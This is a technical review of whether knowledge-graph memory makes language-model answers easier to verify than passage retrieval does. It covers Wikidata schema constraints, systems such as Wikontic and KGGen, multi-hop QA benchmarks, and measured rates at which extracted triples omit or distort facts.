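# Knowledge graphs as checkable memory for language models: are answers from structured retrieval easier to verify than answers from passages?

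## What are passage memory and graph memory, and what counts as checking an answer?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can answer many factual questions from what it retained. Users cannot look up which document such an answer came from, so developers often give the model an outside memory. A search program finds relevant material, and the model receives it along with the question. Anyone who doubts the answer can look at the same material.

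A passage memory stores the documents' own words, cut into passages, while a graph memory stores short facts that a model extracted from the documents beforehand and linked into a graph. Builders of graph memories often describe them as easier to verify. For example, *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a program that builds such graphs from text, says they provide "structured, verifiable grounding" for language models. But "verifiable" covers several properties, and a memory can have only some of them.

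### Passage retrieval

Papers usually call passage retrieval "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG. Before any question arrives, a program splits the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the program fetches the chunks with the nearest vectors. The language model then writes an answer with those chunks in its prompt.

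Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) used a typical configuration to compare passage and graph methods in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They used chunks of about 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and retrieved ten per question. Some systems add a reranker, a model that compares each retrieved chunk with the question and reorders the list. Others search again after each step of reasoning.

Chepurova and colleagues use the example sentence "In 2010, Christopher Nolan directed the science fiction movie Inception". A passage memory stores this sentence word for word in a chunk, along with the sentences around it. The question "Who directed Inception?" has a vector close to that chunk's, so the program fetches the chunk and the model reads the sentence. A checker can read it too, though ten chunks of 256 tokens come to nearly two thousand words. Splitting text into chunks can also lose information.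 If one chunk ends with Nolan's name and the next begins "He directed", the later chunk no longer identifies the director.

### Triples, knowledge graphs and schemas

A triple is one fact stored as subject, relation and object, such as (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which the entities are nodes and the relations are the links between them. If the graph also contains (Christopher Nolan, place of birth, London), a program can follow the links from the film to its director's birthplace, even if the two facts came from different documents.

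A schema, which papers often call an ontology, is a set of rules about which types of entity each relation may join. Many projects take theirs from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. It had more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues explain its structure with the footballer Lionel Messi in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*. Messi is item Q615, and "country of citizenship" is property P27, "property" being Wikidata's word for a relation. Two triples use that property to link Messi to Argentina and to Spain. The triples alone don't record when each citizenship began, so editors add a qualifier to each, which is a detail that limits when or where the fact holds. Here the qualifiers are start times of 1987 for Argentina and 2005 for Spain.

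A Wikidata statement can also carry a reference. The reference for Messi's height is a page on FC Barcelona's website. The University of Edinburgh's *getting started* guide for new editors recommends adding references so that others can verify the information.

The schema itself consists of constraints on properties. A subject type constraint limits which kinds of item may have a property. Under Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Subject class*, for example, only humans and animals should have a date of birth. Subclasses count, so a skyscraper satisfies a rule that requires a building. A value type constraint limits which kinds of item may be the property's object. The 2022 text of Wikidata's *Property talk:P57* requires the subject of "director" to be a film, play, video game or similar work, and the object to be a human.

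Ferranti and colleagues counted 32 types of constraint in 2023 and estimated that at least one applies to 99% of properties. Editors can list exceptions, such as the Canary Islands, which have two capitals and are exempt from the rule that a territory has one. Breaking a constraint does not remove a statement. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020), a formal account of Wikidata's meaning, states that constraints add nothing to what Wikidata asserts and only signal that something looks questionable.

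A graph memory stores the *Inception* sentence as a triple. In the example from Chepurova and colleagues, a language model first writes (Nolan, directed, Inception), with the types "human" and "film" and the qualifier "point in time: 2010". Later steps match the names and relations to those in the graph and Wikidata, which gives (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). This triple omits the words "science fiction", which are kept only if the model writes a separate triple for them.

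The date uses the qualifier "point in time", which is not among those the 2022 talk page allows for "director", so the triple would break one of Wikidata's rules even though it satisfies the type rules. Chepurova and colleagues' final check covers only types and relations, and a reported rate of schema conformance depends on which rules the program tested. A graph of this kind also takes only its rules from Wikidata. A model extracts its facts from the documents, and no volunteer has reviewed them.

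### Three ways of using a graph

In triples-only retrieval, the model receives triples and none of the original text. In Wikontic, which works this way, the model breaks a question into up to five smaller ones, finds the entities in each, and answers from the triples around them. For the film question, the model would receive the director triple and its date, and a checker would see the same information.

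Graph-guided passage retrieval keeps the original text as the evidence and uses the graph to choose which parts to read. HippoRAG 2, one of the systems that Han and colleagues tested, links entities to the chunks that mention them, then finds the entities relevant to a question and fetches their chunks. An extraction error can make such a system miss the *Inception* passage, but it cannot add a false sentence to the text the model reads.

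Microsoft's GraphRAG groups related entities into clusters, and those into larger clusters, and a language model writes a summary report on each. A "local" search combines reports on the smaller clusters with the entities in the question and their neighbours in the graph. A "global" search uses reports on the largest clusters, which may barely mention a single film or leave it out. To find the original wording, a checker has to trace the report back to the triples, and the triples back to the text.

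Writers use "GraphRAG" to mean different things. Han and colleagues use it for a whole family of retrieval methods, including hybrids that supply triples with their source text and RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries without a knowledge graph. Others mean only Microsoft's system. Results for one design do not carry over to another. In Han and colleagues' tests, triples-only retrieval did much worse than plain passage retrieval on questions where HippoRAG 2 came close to or beat it. A claim that "graphs" do better or worse than passages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was given.

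### What "verifiable" can mean

An answer can fail a check at several points. The table separates them, with a possible failure for the *Inception* example in each case.

| Test | What it asks | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction fidelity | Does the source text support the stored triple? | The graph holds (Inception, director, Leonardo DiCaprio) |
| Schema conformance | Do the entity types and the relation obey the schema? | The graph holds (Christopher Nolan, director, Inception), with a person where the schema requires a work |
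| Support | Does the answer follow from the evidence shown with it? | The answer includes the year, and the triple shown has no date |
| Faithful use | Did the model derive the answer from that evidence? | The evidence names Nolan, but the model would have answered "Nolan" whatever the evidence was |
| Checking effort | Can a person confirm all this with reasonable effort? | The triple has no link back to its article |

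A stored passage always passes the fidelity test because it is the source text. In a graph, each triple has to be checked against its source. If the source is wrong, neither kind of memory corrects it.

Only graphs allow the schema test, since a paragraph has no typed entities and relations for a program to compare with a rule. This is an advantage because software can check millions of triples without a human reader, but the test can accept false triples and reject true ones. The false triple (Inception, director, Steven Spielberg) passes because it joins a film to a human. In 2015 a Wikidata editor noted on the talk page for "director" that many violations came from directing duos, because a duo is a group and the rule requires a human.

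Support and faithful use apply to both memories, but evidence can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. *Inception* appears many times in most language models' training data, so a model could name its director correctly without using the evidence. An experimenter could test for this by replacing Nolan's name in the evidence with an invented one and seeing whether the answer changes.

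A triple takes a second to read, while a chunk takes perhaps a minute. But the shorter reading time helps little unless the checker can tell whether the triple is true to its source. That requires a provenance link, a stored pointer from the triple to the sentence or document it came from. A careful checker who follows the link ends up reading the passage anyway, so the graph saves some searching but very little reading.

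Most studies of graph memory infer verifiability from accuracy, schema conformance, or answer coverage (the share of questions whose correct answer appears somewhere in the graph or in the retrieved evidence) rather than measuring it directly. Chepurova and colleagues, for example, treat question answering from triples alone as a "functional proxy" for a graph's correctness and completeness, arguing that bad or missing triples should make correct answers harder to produce. This is partly reasonable, since a model without the original text cannot use it to repair a faulty triple. But the model can still answer from its training, and one right answer doesn't show that the other triples in the graph are sound.

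### Multi-hop questions and their scores

Much of the evidence comes from multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts, usually from different documents. One asks which earlier band included the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album *Apple* came out. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about another album connects Wood with the band Malfunkshun. A graph should suit these questions because it stores links between facts.

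They also ought to be hard, and *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple model of why. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets a question of *k* steps right with probability at most *p^k*. At *p* = 0.8, that is 0.64 for two steps and about 0.41 for four. But a system may be able to skip the early steps and guess the last one, in which case its chance of success need not fall as the chain grows.

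A system can skip a step when asked, for example, about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so the system can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) applies a test for this that presents the question twice, each time with only one of the two necessary paragraphs. A system that still answers correctly probably hasn't been combining the facts.

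The Vonnegut and Mother Love Bone questions both come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers read one paragraph from each of two related Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that needs both. They also marked the sentences that determine the answer. In the "distractor" setting, a system receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones.

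MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues built them by chaining single-hop questions. They used trained models to filter out later questions that a system could answer without the preceding step, and opening questions that it could answer without any paragraph. Those models date from 2021, so a 2026 model may well be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the paragraphs.

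Both datasets are still in use. The graph-based method *KGCaRe* (2026) used 500 HotpotQA questions for its tests, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set.

The usual scores are exact match and F1, in the form that *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset, gave them. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, recall *R* is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced, and

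F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the accepted answer is "Barack Obama" and the system writes "President Barack Obama". Two of its three words match, so *P* = 2/3. Both accepted words appear, so *R* = 1, and F1 = (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8. Exact match would score this answer 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the highest score counts, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

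Partial credit can give points to a wrong answer. If the accepted answer is "Christopher Nolan" and a system names Jonathan Nolan, the director's brother, it gets one of two words right and scores 0.5. Neither measure depends on the evidence for an answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a documented answer.

As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues also score the sentences a system picks as evidence against the ones the crowd workers marked. They multiply the answer and evidence precisions, do the same for the recalls, and compute a joint F1 from the two products. A system that answers perfectly but picks only half of the marked sentences, and no others, gets a joint F1 of 0.67. This score comes closer to measuring support, but it does not establish faithful use. In their baseline model, a separate classifier chose the sentences, so the model could pick the right ones without relying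 on them for the answer.

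## How is text turned into a graph that follows Wikidata's schema?

To turn text into triples, a program needs names for the relations. In closed extraction, developers fix a list of relations in advance and the model can use only those. In open extraction, the model describes each relation in its own words. Several systems combine the two by letting the model extract freely and then translating its wording into Wikidata's. A language model also does much of the translating, which matters for checking because a model, unlike a fixed rule, may not give the same result every time.

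### Closed and open extraction

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) includes a typical prompt for closed extraction. The model receives a text and two entities, and must choose exactly one relation from a list that includes "author", "cast member", "director" and "genre". The list suits the *Inception* sentence, but lists like this rarely have a relation for the fact that Nolan turned down a film, so the program either loses that fact or stores it under a wrong relation.

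Closed systems used to need training on annotated examples for each new schema. Chepurova and colleagues point out that such examples are scarce and retraining is expensive. Prompting avoids the training, but the prompt has to list every relation in the schema, which becomes impractical when there are thousands.

Open extraction has no such limit, but it can record one fact in several forms. Chepurova and colleagues give the example of "NYC located in USA" and "New York City in-country United States". These state the same fact, but a program that compares names treats them as involving two cities, two countries and two relations. A search starting from "NYC" will miss anything stored under "New York City", and correcting a mistake in one copy may leave the other wrong.

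Nodes with meaningless names are also a problem. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *KGGen* that OpenIE, an extraction program that predates large language models, often made nodes out of words such as "it" and "are". These became some of the best-connected nodes in the graph.

Feng, Wu and Meng (2024), in *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema*, made an early attempt to combine the breadth of open extraction with Wikidata's vocabulary. A language model first writes questions that the documents can answer, along with the answers. For an article about *Inception*, one question might be "Who directed the film?" The model then names the relation behind each question and describes what it means and which types of entity it connects. An embedding search finds the Wikidata property with the closest description, and the model judges whether the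 relation and the property mean the same thing.

If a new relation matches a Wikidata property, the program adopts Wikidata's property. Otherwise, it drops the relation if the user wants a fixed schema and keeps it if not. Finally, the model turns the questions and answers into triples that use the resulting schema, so the graph leaves out any fact the questions don't cover.

Feng and colleagues tried both settings and compared the triples with reference triples from existing datasets, using an F1 score that gives credit for partial matches. With a fixed schema and the small model Mistral-7B, the program scored 0.66 on Wikipedia sentences and 0.73 on scientific texts. When it could keep new relations, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.58. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counts a correct triple with a new relation as a mistake because the reference triples use only the datasets'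 own relations.

### How Wikontic builds a graph

Wikontic also extracts first and translates afterwards, but it works from the text itself and compares every triple with Wikidata's type constraints. Its developers first used fixed rules, without a language model, to build a database of 2,464 Wikidata properties, leaving out those that only point to media files or identifiers in other databases. For each property, the database lists the types that Wikidata allows as subject and object. It also holds Wikidata's hierarchy of types.

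Each new text then goes through five steps. The table follows an example from a demonstration paper by Chepurova and colleagues, which uses a slightly shorter sentence: "In 2010, Nolan directed the science fiction movie Inception".

| Step | What decides | The director triple | The genre triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Language model | (Nolan, directed, Inception), joining a human and a movie, with the year 2010 | (Inception, genre, science fiction), joining a movie and a genre |
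| Types | Search proposes, model chooses | "Movie" becomes "film" | "Movie" becomes "film" and "genre" becomes "film genre" |
| Relation | Rule proposes, model chooses | (Inception, director, Nolan) | No change |
| Names | Search proposes, model chooses | (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan) | No change |
| Final check | Rule | Passes | Passes |

**Extraction.** The prompt specifies Wikidata-style triples but does not list Wikidata's relations, so this is open extraction. The model selects the facts to record, the entity types, and the details to attach as qualifiers. Here it writes a separate triple for the genre, which keeps the words "science fiction". No later step searches the text for missed facts.

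**Types.** The model's word for a type, such as "movie", may not be the one Wikidata uses. A program compares the model's word with the names and aliases of Wikidata's types and fetches the ten closest. The model reads these alongside the original text and picks one. A rule then adds the broader types above it, so *Inception* also counts as an audiovisual work.

**Relation.** The program uses a rule to list every relation that the schema permits between the two entities' types, in either direction. Both directions are needed because the model's "directed" runs from the person to the film, whereas Wikidata's "director" runs from the film to the person. The program sorts the list by similarity to "directed", and the model chooses from it. Choosing "director" reverses the triple. The rule excludes relations that make no sense between a film and a human, such as "capital", but it also permits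 "producer" and "cast member", which the model can tell apart from "director" only by reading the sentence.

To match "Nolan" to an existing entity, the program searches the graph for entities that have a similar name or alias and the same type or a compatible broader one. It gives the model up to ten candidates, and the model decides whether any of them is the same person. If an earlier text added Christopher Nolan to the graph and the model matches him, the program uses that name in the triple and stores "Nolan" as an alias. Otherwise it adds "Nolan" as a new entity. The names in a graph therefore depend partly on the order in which the program processed the documents.

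The candidate names come from earlier documents, not Wikidata. The finished triple uses Wikidata's types and relation, but it does not link to Wikidata's entry for Nolan, where a checker could look for a reference. The model can also match "Nolan" to the wrong person, such as the director's brother Jonathan. The film would then move to Jonathan's entry and still satisfy the type rules.

Finally, a rule tests whether the schema contains each triple's types and relation, and whether the relation permits those types. The program flags triples that fail but keeps them in the graph. Chepurova and colleagues explain that these triples are still connected to the other facts, and that the flags show a user what may need revision.

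Triples can fail to conform to the schema even though the model has just chosen from a list of permitted relations, perhaps because models do not always stick to it. The failure rate depends heavily on the model. Chepurova and colleagues report that 3.5% of triples failed in their test. In *Better Later Than Sooner*, Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio (2026) ran Wikontic on HotpotQA's passages with two open models. About 1% of triples failed with the larger model and 23% with the smaller one. These figures measure only schema conformance.

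No step checks whether the sentence supports the finished triple. The model can see the text when it chooses types, relations and names, which should prevent some mistakes. But the type and relation prompts printed by Chepurova and colleagues instruct it to choose the most appropriate candidate, with no option to reject the triple. If the model misread the sentence during extraction, the later steps may just restate the misreading in Wikidata's vocabulary.

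### How Wikontic answers a question

Suppose the graph also contains Nolan's birthplace, and the question is "Where was the director of *Inception* born?" Wikontic answers this in steps. A language model first writes a simpler question that needs one fact, "Who directed *Inception*?" It then names entities that might help, and a similarity search finds entities with similar names in the graph. The model selects the relevant ones, in this case *Inception*.

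A program collects the triples around the selected entities, with their qualifiers, and the model answers from them. In the demonstration version, the program follows links up to five steps from each entity. That can bring in much more than the director triple, so even a short answer can come with a lot of evidence.

The model then uses this answer to rewrite the original question as "Where was Christopher Nolan born?" It repeats the same steps and answers "London". After each round, the model is given a separate prompt to judge whether the answers so far settle the original question. In one of the examples in this prompt, the question is which country's capital is closest to Nikola Tesla's birthplace. Knowing that Tesla was born in Smiljan, Croatia, isn't enough to answer it, so the model has to continue. After five rounds, it must give a final answer regardless.

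A language model divides the question, selects the relevant entities, interprets the triples and determines when to stop. Only the similarity search, the collection of triples and the five-round limit follow fixed rules.

A checker can follow the simpler questions and their answers one at a time, which is easier than judging a single answer to a compound question. But a mistake in one round carries into the next. If the model wrongly answers "Jonathan Nolan" in the first round, it will then look up Jonathan's birthplace, and that lookup may be accurate even though it is about the wrong person.

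The prompt for selecting entities also has a weakness, because it states that at least one entity in the list is relevant and forbids an empty reply. If the graph has no entry for *Inception*, the model must still choose something, perhaps another of Nolan's films. It might then answer from triples about the wrong film when it should report that the graph doesn't contain the fact.

### Other places to put the schema

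KGGen, a program by Mo and colleagues, uses no outside schema. One call to a language model lists the entities in a text, and another writes the relations between them. The program combines the results from all the texts and converts them to lower case. The model then looks through the full list of entities for names that mean the same thing and proposes one group at a time, which a separate call accepts or rejects. When proposals keep failing, the program checks the remaining names in batches to see whether they belong in an existing group. It handles relations in much the same way.

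This should merge "NYC" and "New York City". Mo and colleagues also want "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" to become one entity, which shows how loosely the program can match meanings. They acknowledge that it sometimes merges too much or too little. The finished graph is tidier, but there is still no outside rule to test its triples against.

*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that derives a schema from the text. The program starts with open extraction much like Wikontic's, merges synonyms, and has a model arrange the types into a hierarchy by judging whether one is a kind of another. For example, "movie" merges with "film", and "documentary film" goes under it. A rule then sets each relation's constraint to the closest shared parent of the types that the relation joined in the extracted triples.

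They compared the results with hand-made schemas based on Wikidata, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. The types matched exactly in 54% to 59% of cases, and most of the others were only broader or narrower than the reference. The constraints matched exactly in only 9% to 12% of cases, and in 3% to 5% when the program started from Wikidata's own classes.

One overly broad type is enough to loosen a constraint, because the shared parent has to cover it. The rules also come from the same triples they would have to test, so a mistake the model makes often enough becomes part of the schema. Wikidata's constraints don't have this problem, because editors wrote them without reference to the documents.

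*Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) puts the schema in the prompt instead. Its program runs three kinds of prompt on each text, one of which requires an exact quotation as evidence for every triple. Fixed rules then filter the triples. A triple passes if at least two prompts produced it and the text contains both entities' names. Otherwise, it can still pass because of its quotation or because its wording is close enough to the text.

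The filter targets facts that have no basis in the source text, which Wikontic's final check does not test for. Tiwari and colleagues use a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth in Ulm and his theory of relativity. A model might add that Einstein was Swiss, which is true and fits the schema but is not supported by the sentence. The filter stops many such additions by requiring the names to appear in the text. It is less useful when both names are present but the relation between them is wrong, because its rules only compare words.

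A schema in the prompt also has to be fairly small. Tiwari and colleagues tested their program on a benchmark whose schemas have roughly 15 to 20 relations each. When Loconte and colleagues put a much larger set of Wikidata's rules in the prompt, the larger of their two models extracted about 67,000 triples from HotpotQA's passages, compared with 114,000 when it extracted freely. But the smaller model extracted more triples with the rules in the prompt.

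Loconte and colleagues' own method translates words for types and relations into Wikidata names after extraction, handling each distinct word only once, however many triples contain it. An embedding search finds the nearest Wikidata name, and the method calls a language model only if several names are almost equally close. This saves many model calls, but it assumes that a word always means the same thing. For example, "directed" would get a single translation even if some sentences were about films and others about laboratories.

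The program then uses rules to find triples that break the schema. The translated triple (Nolan, director, Inception) would break it, but the reversed triple obeys it, so the program swaps the two entities without using a model. In Wikontic, the model makes this decision. For other violations, a model can replace the relation or give an entity an additional type. For example, if "director" joined a laboratory to its head, the rules would flag the triple and the model could choose a better relation.

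Unlike Wikontic, the method also applies Wikidata's rules about qualifiers, including which ones each relation allows. With the larger model, the corrections raised the share of triples that obey the schema from 68% to 98%. But some corrections make a triple pass by adding a type, which can also let a false triple pass.

*ONTOKG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from Wikidata's existing facts rather than from documents. It removes bulk imports, such as records of scientific articles, and sorts the remaining 34.6 million of about 100 million entries into eight categories. It then treats each property either as an attribute, such as a company's number of employees, or as a link to another entity, such as a subsidiary. Li and colleagues derived the categories from existing schemas, including Wikidata's own. A language model then proposed a category and smaller group for each type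 of entity, people reviewed the proposals, and fixed rules applied the result to the data. Because the graph contains only facts that Wikidata already held, a model cannot add a false one by misreading a document.

Li and colleagues also use their categories to process new text, but the output is a list of entities, not triples. Their prompt asks for each entity's category, descriptive tags and a short note on its context. From the *Inception* sentence, a model could label Nolan as a person in entertainment and *Inception* as a film, but the output has no field for the relation between them.

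## What is lost or distorted when text becomes triples?

A program that extracts triples can omit a fact, such as the genre of *Inception*, or distort one, such as by storing the wrong director. Distortion is easier to catch because a checker can compare the triple with its source. An omitted fact has no triple to compare, so a checker can find it only by rereading the text. An omission can also cause a distortion. If a study finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60, and the program stores (drug, lowers, blood pressure), the triple omits the patients' age and so also covers people who weren't in the study.

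### How much of the text reaches the graph

Mo and colleagues created a test of omission, now called MINE-1, to go with KGGen. A language model wrote 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, on topics from history to psychology, and listed 15 facts from each. Mo and colleagues confirmed by hand that the articles contain these facts. The program under test then turns each article into a graph.

For each fact, an embedding search finds the nodes closest to it in meaning and collects everything within two links of them. A language model then reads the collected triples and judges whether the fact follows from them alone. An article's score is the percentage of its 15 facts that pass, and a program's score is the average over all the articles.

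One of the facts is that decentralization gives users of cryptocurrencies more control over their funds. KGGen's graph contained (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds), and the judge passed the fact, although neither triple attributes the control to decentralization. The judge supplied that connection, so a graph can score high even when some meaning has been lost.

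Chepurova and colleagues ran Wikontic on the same test. The table lists their results alongside Mo and colleagues' score for OpenIE, the older extraction program.

| Program | Language model | Average MINE-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Wikontic | GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Wikontic | GPT-4o | 84% |
| KGGen | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% |
| KGGen | GPT-4o | 66% |
| GraphRAG | GPT-4o | 48% |
| KGGen | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44% |
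| OpenIE | None | 30% |

With GPT-4o, Wikontic scores 18 points higher than KGGen. But KGGen's score varies by 29 points depending on the model, so comparing two programs means little unless both use the same model.

Extra steps can also make omission worse. *SocraticKG* (2026) reports that GraphRAG and KGGen retained fewer facts on this test than a plain prompt asking a model for triples. KGGen first lists the entities in a text, and if it misses one, it also loses the facts about that entity. GraphRAG focuses on summarizing groups of entities and keeps fewer individual facts. The program in *SocraticKG*, much like Feng and colleagues' program, first has a model write questions and answers about the text, then extracts triples from them. It retained more facts than the plain prompt with every model tested.

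Mo and colleagues describe their scores as a comparison of "extraction fidelity", but MINE-1 does not measure the share of stored triples that the text supports. A program could add thousands of false triples without lowering its score, as long as the search still found the right ones. A fact can also fail the test when it is in the graph but the search misses it. Wikontic's 86% means a model could find and infer 86% of the listed facts. Since a language model wrote the articles, they may be easier to extract from than a research paper or a contract.

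### Whether the graph contains the answer

A graph used for answering questions only has to keep the facts that people ask about. Chepurova and colleagues therefore measured answer coverage on 80 MuSiQue questions, building a separate graph from each question's paragraphs. They compared Wikontic with HippoRAG (the predecessor of HippoRAG 2) and AriGraph, which builds a graph as long-term memory for an AI agent. All three used GPT-4o mini.

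| Program | Answer anywhere in the graph | Within five links of the question's entities | Within ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 96.3% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Wikontic | 96.2% | 66.3% | 68.8% |
| AriGraph | 79.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

Wikontic and HippoRAG each cover about 77 of 80 questions (96%), well above the 65.8% coverage that Han and colleagues found in a separate test. Wikontic's coverage drops to 85.0% without qualifiers, presumably because some answers, such as dates, appear only in qualifiers.

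The other two columns matter more for answering, since Wikontic looks for answers by following links. For 22 of the 80 questions, the answer was in the graph but not within ten links of the question's entities. Ten links should have been enough, since MuSiQue's questions take two to four steps and Wikontic's graphs have only about 249 entities on average. Going from five links to ten added only two answers, which suggests that most of the 22 had no path at all because the graph kept the answer's name but lost a fact leading to it. Wikontic may still reach some of these answers, because it searches by name after each simpler question and can jump between unlinked copies of the same entity.

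Even the first column relies on a loose test, which converts names to lower case, removes punctuation, and counts a match whenever one name contains the other. "Nolan" matches "Christopher Nolan", as intended, but "U.S." becomes "us" and matches "Austria". The test also ignores relations, so if the question is where Nolan was born, "London" counts as covered even if the graph mentions the city only as a filming location.

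Chepurova and colleagues misdescribe this result in their abstract, which says the correct answer appears in "96% of generated triplets". The 96% is the share of questions whose answer appears among the triples, not the share of triples that contain an answer. Their conclusion reports 97.5% coverage, and 70% within ten links, but those figures are for a version of Wikontic without the schema steps.

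### How often triples distort the text

Published figures for distortion vary widely. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), Shi, Ma and colleagues found problems in 2.4% of the triples they audited. In *Dissecting GraphRAG* (2026), Nishida, Munne and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini extracted relations from Wikipedia articles with a precision of 10.8%. Much of the gap arises because the two groups compared the triples with different things.

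Shi and colleagues' program writes research reports from web pages. It saves excerpts and a short summary of each useful page as evidence, and a model extracts triples from these. The researchers audited all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks against this evidence. For 1.48% of the triples, the evidence was related but did not directly state the fact. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% changed the meaning or direction of the relation. In one triple from this last group, media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people worsened the legal barriers that transgender people face. The correct version was that the misrepresentation resulted from the barriers.

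The audit may understate distortion because the program had already summarized each web page. If a summary misreported its page, a triple could match the summary and still misrepresent the page. Shi and colleagues also don't say whether people or a model judged the triples.

Nishida and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's triples with those that human annotators had recorded for the DocRED dataset. Precision here is the share of the model's triples that match an annotation. If the annotators had recorded only the director from the *Inception* sentence, a model that wrote both the director and genre triples would score 50%, even though the sentence supports both. Nishida and colleagues don't report precision for their system's answers because a plausible answer may be correct even if the annotations lack it.

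Missing annotations can't explain the whole result, though. GPT-4o mini also found only 18.7% of the relations the annotators did record, and writing extra correct triples does not lower that figure. Some of the misses may be correct facts under a relation name that the dataset doesn't use. On CDR, a set of medical abstracts with a single relation, the same model found 90.2% of the recorded relations, at 38.2% precision. Choosing the right relation from DocRED's longer list was probably a large part of the difficulty.

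GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models seem to invent less. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 papers about children's mental well-being. The prompts contained no schema or worked examples. GPT-4.1 rated the results from 0 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and relevance. Most models averaged about 4, and invented content was rare. Five experts also rated 249 of the triples and agreed exactly with GPT-4.1 on 81% of them. The ratings don't show what share of the triples was faithful, because a 4 allows for minor errors.

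The models in this study could use whole phrases as nodes, such as "infant television viewing at 12 months of age". A shorter node would lose the age, which is part of the finding. But a phrase that specific will rarely appear in another paper, so facts from different papers remain in separate pieces of the graph. Chen and colleagues connect the pieces by adding broader concepts, such as "infant media exposure", while keeping the detailed nodes.

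### What extraction errors do to answers

Nishida and colleagues also tested how much better triples improve the answers. They wrote questions from the human-annotated triples in both datasets. CDR-QA covers 1,500 abstracts about chemicals that cause diseases, and DocRED-QA covers 4,051 Wikipedia articles. Each has 384 questions, divided equally among three types:

- **Neighbourhood questions** ask for everything that has a given relation to one entity, such as the platforms on which the game *Shadowrun Returns* came out.
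- **Intersection questions** ask what two entities have in common, such as the teams for which two baseball players both played.
- **Multi-hop questions** follow two links, for example to find what Emily Brontë's siblings wrote.

Every question has at least two correct answers. The score is answer recall, the share of correct answers that appear in the system's reply, so wrong extra answers don't lower it. Nishida and colleagues pool all the answers within each question type, so questions with many answers dominate the score. One multi-hop question in DocRED-QA has 2,264 answers, more than a quarter of the total for its type. Low scores are therefore expected.

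The system resembles Microsoft's GraphRAG. GPT-4o mini writes the cluster reports, and GPT-4o answers from the ten most relevant chunks of those reports, without access to the original text. Nishida and colleagues kept this setup fixed and tried three sources of triples: the human annotations, a set of small models trained on such annotations, and GPT-4o mini with three examples in its prompt.

| Source of triples | CDR relation precision | CDR-QA answer recall | DocRED relation precision | DocRED-QA answer recall |
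|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 18.3% |
| Small trained models | 66.0% | 7.7% | 66.5% | 18.2% |
| Prompted GPT-4o mini | 38.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 14.5% |

Worse triples led to worse answers, but the effect on DocRED-QA was surprisingly small. With the human annotations, the retrieved reports covered 45.1% of the triples needed for the answers. With GPT-4o mini's triples, they covered only 5.6%, yet answer recall fell by less than four points. GPT-4o had probably learned many of these Wikipedia facts in training. Some extracted triples may also have supported an answer without matching an annotation. In either case, answer recall is a poor measure of how faithfully the triples represent the text.

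Nishida and colleagues then improved the rest of the system by grouping each entity with only its immediate neighbours and replacing the model-written reports with a template that lists every triple in the group. With both changes, answer recall reached 56.7% on CDR-QA and 26.7% on DocRED-QA. With the smaller groups alone, CDR-QA recall was only 33.5%. The model often left facts out of its reports or added irrelevant and invented ones, so turning triples back into prose can lose information a second time.

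Nishida and colleagues are inconsistent about which triples produced the 56.7%. In their main discussion, they credit the small trained models, but their ablation table, which swaps out one part of the system at a time, lists the same score under human-annotated triples. The table is almost certainly right, because a later passage also describes the best system as using human annotations. With GPT-4o mini's triples instead, recall falls to 28.0% on CDR-QA and 21.1% on DocRED-QA. No table gives a score for the trained models with the improved settings.

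The system thus achieves 56.7% with human-annotated triples rather than automatically extracted ones. Its score also benefits because Nishida and colleagues derived the answers from those same triples, so the graph contains every answer. A company building a graph from its own documents would have no such annotations.

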